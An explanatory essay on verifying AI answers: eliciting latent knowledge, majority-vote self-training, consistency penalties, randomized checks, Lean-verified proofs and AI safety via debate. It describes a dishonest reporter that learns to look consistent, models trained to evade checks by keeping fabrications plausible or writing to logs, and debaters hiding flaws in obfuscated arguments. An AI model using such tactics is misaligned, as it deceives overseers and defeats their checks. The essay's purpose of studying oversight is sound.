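The human simulator almost never reports both events, because either one is enough to explain the video. Both could happen in the vault at once, so the pattern comes from how a person would reason about the video. A checker could notice this pattern without knowing whether any single report was true.

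Training could penalize inconsistency, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter could then learn to look consistent instead of becoming honest. They suspect that a dishonest way to pass the checks always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They also argue that passing dishonestly could take little effort, because that effort depends mainly on how complicated people's picture of the world is, while the effort of honest translation grows with the complexity of the predictor, which has no obvious limit.

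They call this argument "very far from watertight" and propose several replies:

- Combine the consistency penalty with a limit on computation, and look for checks that are much cheaper to pass by translating honestly.
- Use a few known facts to find the right concept inside the predictor. Diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. If those facts single out one internal concept, everything else people know about diamonds can test whether it is the right one.
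- Examine why the reporter's answers are consistent, since the two reporters would be consistent for different reasons.

A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that the human simulator gives the same reassuring answer too often. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the objection that answers can vary at random without becoming more honest.

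All of this is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any case, however unlikely, that defeats it. They don't show that real models become human simulators. The blog-post experiment is a small piece of evidence that it is easy to get some better-than-human answers from a model. But it was an ordinary classification task, and nothing in it had rewarded the model for matching human mistakes.

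### Rewarding agreement

A much simpler way to train for consistency is to reward a model for agreeing with itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 if it didn't, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded answers more likely. The model trained on the test questions but never saw the correct answers.

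| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard math competition | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC, an easier one | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Training on one test also improved the results on others, so the model hadn't just memorized its most common answers. In some cases the trained model also beat the original model's majority vote, because the votes improved during training. On AIME, the gain corresponds to about eight of the 30 problems.

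Voting helps even a model that is right only 13% of the time, partly because many answers get the right reward even when a wrong answer wins. Suppose that one of ten answers is right, three give the same wrong number, and the other six are all different and wrong. The wrong number wins, so the three answers that gave it are wrongly rewarded and the right answer wrongly gets nothing, but the other six correctly get nothing. On multiple-choice questions such as GPQA's, wrong answers coincide more often, which may be one reason the model didn't improve there.

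A model earns the maximum reward by giving the same answer each time it sees a question, whether or not the answer is true, so it could succeed by answering "7" to every question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer to a question can win the vote and earn the reward, which makes it more popular in the next round. Checking the answers with an outside tool can break this cycle. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) notes that votes can amplify noise when the winner is only slightly ahead, so its method rewards an answer only if the agreement is strong. That doesn't help when the model strongly favors a wrong answer, which *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns can happen.

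*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) separates two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. One is bad luck with a limited number of samples. The other is bias, meaning that the wrong answer would win even with unlimited samples. The researchers reduced the harm from bad luck and matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. They write that bias generally can't be identified without outside information.

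Training a model to be consistent can make its errors harder to detect even before its accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 80% of the time. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other answers the remaining 20%. It is right 65% of the time overall, and resampling is useful because answers to the 30 hard questions vary more. Now suppose that training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question. Accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now gives the same wrong answer every time on the 30 hard questions, so resampling can't detect any of those errors.

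### Penalizing irrational choices

Rewarding a model for repeating its answers is a crude measure of consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three stricter measures based on theorems in economics. Each is a penalty that software can calculate from a model's answers to invented problems. The first is the guaranteed betting profit that the previous section used to measure incoherent forecasts. The second tests the model's choices between goods, and the third tests whether its beliefs and preferences fit together when it invests under uncertainty.

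The second penalty requires only a shopping list. Suppose a model plays a shopper who has $10 to spend each week and whose tastes don't change.

| | Price of apples | Price of bread | The model buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

In week 1, the model could have bought the second basket and kept $2, so it seems to prefer the first. In week 2, it could have bought the first basket and kept $2, so it seems to prefer the second. If the model always prefers more to less, no stable preferences explain both choices. The penalty is based on how far the budgets would have to shrink for the conflict to disappear. Here they would have to shrink to 80% of their original size, so the penalty is 0.2.

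The conditions in these theorems are both necessary and sufficient. If a model's choices pass, some set of preferences explains all of them, so no other test of the same kind of rationality could reveal an inconsistency in the same data. By contrast, each check in the earlier sections covers only part of what consistency requires.

But the theorems don't establish whether the preferences or beliefs are any good. Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough and that the penalties should only supplement other training. The paper includes no training experiment of its own.

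Other experiments suggest that improving accuracy makes forecasts more consistent more reliably than improving consistency makes them accurate. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events also reduced contradictions between forecasts, even though the training didn't reward consistency. ArbitrageForecaster corrected inconsistencies directly, with mixed effects on accuracy.

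### Which checks keep their value

When a model is trained to pass a check, passing becomes weaker evidence that a claim is sound, and this loss is greater than the loss in how well a flag indicates fabrication. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are fabricated, and a check flags 60% of the fabrications and 5% of the sound claims. After training, the model still fabricates 20% of its claims, but the check flags only 6% of the fabrications and 1% of the sound claims. The share of fabrications rises from about 10% to 19% among claims that pass, and falls from 75% to 60% among flagged claims.

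| | Fabricated, if flagged | Fabricated, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 10% |
| After training | 60% | 19% |

The check now flags few claims, though a flag is still strong evidence of fabrication. Passing barely lowers the chance that a claim is fabricated below the overall rate of 20%. Something similar happened to the forensic tests on medical data once researchers had GPT-4o take those tests into account.

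How much value a check loses depends on where the information it compares comes from. Resampling compares a model's answers only with each other, so training the model to agree with itself can make the check useless. Probability rules and the negation test inside a model are nearly as vulnerable, because many false accounts also satisfy them. Checking the arithmetic within an answer keeps one advantage, since failing the check still proves the answer contains an error. Comparison with a second model keeps some value if its developers trained it separately, but not if both models learn from the same vote.

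Checks against external facts remain the most reliable when a model is trained to pass them, but only if the facts are precise. A population total rules out only absurdly large figures, so a model trained against it could learn to keep its fabricated figures below the total. A log from the system that ran an experiment records the exact result, so training the model to match the log trains it to report the right result. This no longer holds if the model can write to the log.

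Developers can also leave some rules out of training and use them only for testing. When Fluri and colleagues repaired GPT-4's forecasts, the repair helped with one rule but not the others, which suggests that a rule the model hasn't trained on can still expose errors. It will stop doing so once someone uses its results to decide which version of the model to keep, because that selection is a weak form of training to pass the test.

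## Checking proofs and discoveries beyond human expertise

If wrong answers almost never pass a check, the check stays useful even when a model is trained to pass it. In the o3-mini case, one multiplication was enough to test a proposed pair of factors, although factoring a large number can take enormous effort. When checking an answer is that much easier than finding it, a person can grade a model far more capable than they are.

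### Freivalds's test

Suppose a model multiplies two large grids of numbers, the matrices A and B, and reports the result C. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, repeating the work by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much quicker test:

1. Choose a list r of n random entries, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, to get A(Br).
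3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they match, repeat with a new r.

Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, the standard method needs a trillion, while 20 trials need six billion.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model reports 51 instead of 50.

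| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

Each trial misses a wrong product with a probability of at most 1/2. Let D be AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The trial misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. With all the entries of r except the j-th fixed, row i of Dr is a fixed number plus either 0 or d, and at most one of those totals can be zero. Twenty independent trials therefore miss a wrong product with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

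This guarantee doesn't depend on why the product is wrong, because the randomness comes from the checker. But the model must commit to C before it receives r. If it had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put anything in the second column and still pass. With rounded decimals, the checker must also allow a small difference, so it could miss a small error.

### Program checking

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker tests a program's answer to one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always report a fault if the answer being tested is wrong. It must also be faster than any program that solves the problem, so it can't just solve the problem again.

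In one of their examples, a program must decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If it answers yes, the checker can ask for the matching labels and compare the links. A no is harder to check because there is no matching to inspect. The checker therefore flips a coin in secret to pick one of the two networks, relabels it at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same as the first network, ignoring labels. If the two networks really are different, a correct program's answer always matches the coin. If they are the same, the relabeled network gives no information about the coin, so the program's answer will match it only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of a missed error to about one in a million.

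Both tests turn one question into many random ones whose answers are related to the original answer. Few questions have enough structure for that. Rotating a chess position produces a related question, but an engine can answer both consistently and still be useless.

### A counterexample in a tweet

A counterexample can be easy to check even when experts have failed to find one for decades. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture holds that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse it. The counterexample is 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Algebra software can calculate the determinant, and two points that the map sends to the same place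 prove that nothing can reverse it.

Language models were less dependable than algebra software. The blogger minimaxir (2026) asked a range of them about the counterexample. Seven confirmed it, but five rejected it, arguing that the determinant wasn't constant. Someone who asked only one of those five would have dismissed a correct result that a routine calculation could confirm.

### What a proof checker settles

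Software can't verify most theorems by testing a single object, so a checker has to follow the whole argument. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a fairly small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. This makes long proofs much easier to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took people months to verify.

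In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. It would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. A day later, Lean's developers and users declared the proof correct, although nobody had read all of it.

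They could do so because a proof can be valid without being understood. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked that month's results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last.

A valid proof may prove something other than what its author claims. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means."

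### Two theorems about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations show how large the difference between two similar statements can be. They describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid with viscosity ν:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here f is an outside force, such as stirring. A solution "blows up" if it starts smooth and its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. AI helped to prove two theorems about this in 2026:

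- **With a force:** there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force f for which the solution blows up.
- **Without a force:** there is a smooth starting flow for which the solution blows up even though f is zero.

The theorem without a force implies the theorem with a force, because zero is a smooth force. The converse doesn't follow, since a cleverly chosen force might cause the blowup.

In September, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth force is applied, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported this as a solution to the prize problem. The headline is defensible because the official problem accepts a blowup with a smooth force. But Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real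 problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that version in November. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of either theorem, but it wouldn't detect that a reader had confused the two.

### Confirming the statement

For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
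2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
4. Independent proof checkers accept the proof.

The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had examined it, so no one had to trust Alpöge or Claude to write it. Two separate tools then compared the statement with the theorem the code proves.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have let the proof assume its conclusion. Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same file. This helps address a possible weakness in Sutherland's checks, which were run with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had helped to write the proof.

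Checking a formal statement takes more work when there is no trusted version to compare it with. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that someone may have to audit only a few lines for a theorem, but a thousand for a full cryptographic protocol. Liehr and colleagues trained their group with a game in which a language model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once with a subtle mistake, and the players had to find the mistake.

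### Ten signs of a wrong breakthrough

Many claims arrive without a formal proof, and experts can't read them all. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, asked how to decide within ten minutes whether such a paper deserves to be read. Four of his signs concern presentation:

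- The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting software in mathematics.
- A firm claim at the start has turned into "seems to work" by the end.
- The paper spends pages on material every specialist knows.
- It dwells on practical or philosophical consequences.

The other six concern the mathematics:

- The authors misunderstand the question.
- The method would also prove something much stronger, and perhaps false.
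- The result conflicts with a known impossibility theorem.
- The paper plunges into technical detail without a new idea.
- It doesn't build on earlier work.
- The techniques seem too weak for the problem.

The signs about stronger results and impossibility theorems are consistency checks. Aaronson's example is a paper that claims a logic puzzle, 3SAT, always takes a very long time to solve. If the same argument works for 2SAT, a simpler puzzle that computers solve quickly, a reader can tell that the argument is wrong without finding the faulty line.

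The signs about presentation have presumably lost most of their value for papers written by language models, because a model can use TeX and imitate the style of a research paper whether or not its proof works.

### The five-page paper

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator transforms the points of a space in a linear way. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed a bounded operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

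Anyone who judged the paper by earlier claims would have expected it to fail. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts two of those claims.

| Claim | Answer to the question | What a reader could see at once | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen and Gallardo, 2013 | Yes | Two specialists with a new approach | Someone found a gap within days, and they withdrew it |
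| Enflo, 2023 | Yes | 13 pages and one reference, by a mathematician who had solved a related problem | Other mathematicians never accepted it |
| Claude, 2026 | No | Five pages by a language model, with a Lean proof | Correct |

Aaronson's signs work well for the 2023 paper. Brownlowe (2023) pointed out in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* that the paper's reference list had only one entry, which fits the sign of barely referring to earlier work. The signs work poorly for the 2013 claim, which came with a real idea that Cowen and Gallardo published in 2016 without claiming to solve the problem.

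The signs are mixed for Claude's paper. At five pages, it looks too short for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but it credits earlier work, including a construction from an OpenAI result in October on a more modest version of the problem.

A reader can use the impossibility sign as a definite test. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that every compact operator has an invariant subspace. Claude's operator is a limit of simpler operators, which are built from operators on finite-dimensional spaces. If the simpler operators had finite rank, meaning that each mapped the whole space into finitely many dimensions, their limit would be compact and the 1954 theorem would refute the paper. But these operators extend the finite-dimensional ones to the whole space, so they needn't have finite rank.

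The formal proof was much stronger evidence than any of these signs. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran three proof checkers and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s.

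The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the formal statement, which made the statement false. For any operator T and any nonzero point x, the finite combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself and that can't fill a whole Hilbert space. The altered proof failed to compile, as it should have.

Some small differences between the paper and the code remain. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the code obtains the operator as a weaker kind of limit than the paper does, and one estimate contains an extra factor of two. These differences concern only how the theorem is proved. The theorem contradicts Enflo's 2023 claim, so a reader can now know that Enflo's paper contains a mistake without having to find it.

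### What a low prior is for

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 claimed solutions to famous problems is right, and that an expert skimming the papers would find no error in 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the expert finds no error in a paper, the odds that it is right rise from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%. The arithmetic is the same as for fabricated references. Three of Aaronson's readers told him that one paper looked good, but it turned out to contain a bug.

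Now suppose the claim passes a formal check and a person confirms the statement, and that only 1 in 100,000 wrong claims would get this far. If nearly all correct claims with a formal proof pass, the odds that the claim is correct become about 100 to 1. If the starting chance had been ten times lower, the odds would still be about 10 to 1.

When a claim has a low prior, a reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that wrong claims rarely produce. The reviewer can look for a conflict with known theorems, pin down the exact statement and request a formal proof before spending weeks on the text. Running a proof checker is worthwhile even when the chance of success is tiny, because it can be quick. One of Sutherland's independent checkers needed only about 28 minutes for the whole Riemann proof.

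The prior can't show whether a particular claim is right, because it gives every claim in the reference class the same probability, including the few that are right. It also goes out of date. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before Claude Fable 5's counterexample was found. The counterexample was a couple of days old by then, but Claude replied that nobody had found one.

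The same habit can lead a model to doubt its own correct work. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Claude was skeptical of the result at first and needed encouragement to continue. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned from its training text how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are.

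### Laws, special cases and new measurements

Established physical laws can rule out some claims about nature, though no proof checker can show that such a claim is true. Suppose a model predicts what happens when a 2-kilogram cart moving at 3 meters per second hits a stationary 1-kilogram cart. The total momentum, mass times velocity, must stay at 6 kilogram-meters per second. The total energy of motion, ½mv² for each cart, starts at 9 joules and can't increase unless something such as a spring supplies more.

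| Predicted speeds after the collision (m/s) | Momentum | Energy (joules) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 7 | 13.5 | Impossible |
| 0.5 and 5 | 6 | 12.75 | Impossible without added energy |
| 1.5 and 3 | 6 | 6.75 | Possible |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | 9 | Possible |

The last two rows can't both describe the same collision, but the laws alone don't determine which one does. That depends on how bouncy the carts are, which someone has to measure. A formula for all collisions should also give the known answer in special cases. For example, it should predict that two carts of equal mass exchange velocities if they collide without losing energy.

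AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, shows why a checker needs several kinds of test. It predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. To check it against measurements it hadn't seen, its developers trained a version on structures published before October 2019 and compared its predictions with structures from 2021 onward. That version placed about three quarters of the small molecules within two ångströms (0.2 billionths of a meter) of their measured positions.

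This average doesn't show errors that break a hard rule. Many molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and a prediction must match the form specified in the input. The developers reported that 4.4% of the predictions on that test had the wrong handedness. A chemist can spot such an error without knowing the true structure.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) then tested cases where the answer was predictable. They took a protein that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket and replaced the pocket's building blocks, first with tiny ones that can barely hold it and then with bulky ones that leave it no room. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems still tended to put ATP in the pocket. They had apparently learned where ATP usually sits more than the forces that keep it there. Checking predictions against new measurements can miss this weakness when the new proteins resemble those in the training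 data.

### Judging research ideas

A research proposal has no theorem to check and no result to compare with a measurement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences matched an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% among the preferences they held with strong confidence afterward.

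Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

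Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals on TASTE, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. TASTE has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

More fundamentally, the labels record which proposal researchers preferred, not which project would have succeeded. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels are based on peer reviewers' scores, which are also human judgments. A model with consistently poor judgment would pass consistency checks such as asking it to compare the same two proposals in both orders, or looking for cycles in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

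### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Discussion helped the TASTE researchers agree, and some safety researchers hope that arguments between models can help people judge answers they couldn't grade alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue for different answers, with a reward for the one a person picks as the winner. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

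The judge can check a long argument without following all of it, as long as the opposing debater knows where the mistake is. Suppose one debater presents an argument with 1,024 steps. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check.

In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible but at least one is wrong, without knowing which. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the error. The judge can't simply side with an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound argument.

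For example, a debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime, divide the possible factors into a million ranges, and assert that no range contains a factor. Quick tests can prove that a number isn't prime without revealing any factor, so the opponent can know that one of the ranges contains a factor but not which one. The judge could run the quick test too in this case, but a long argument about physics or AI safety usually has no such shortcut.

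Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocol, an honest debater can win with modest computation, even against an opponent with far more. The guarantee covers only questions that a person could in principle settle by a long series of small judgments, and the honest debater must be able to carry out that series. It doesn't help with a conclusion that a model reached by intuition and can't break down into such judgments.

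Their later protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), no longer requires anyone to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden error. The estimator can give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. Each estimate is hard to dispute, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion even though nobody has found the error.

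A sound argument with 1,000 steps could receive the same 37%. The protocol's guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the verdict on the main claim. An honest prover needs an argument that holds up despite some doubt about each part, for instance because several lines of evidence support the same conclusion. Mathematical proofs aren't stable in this way, since one false step can invalidate them, but a proof checker can examine every step and report the one that fails.
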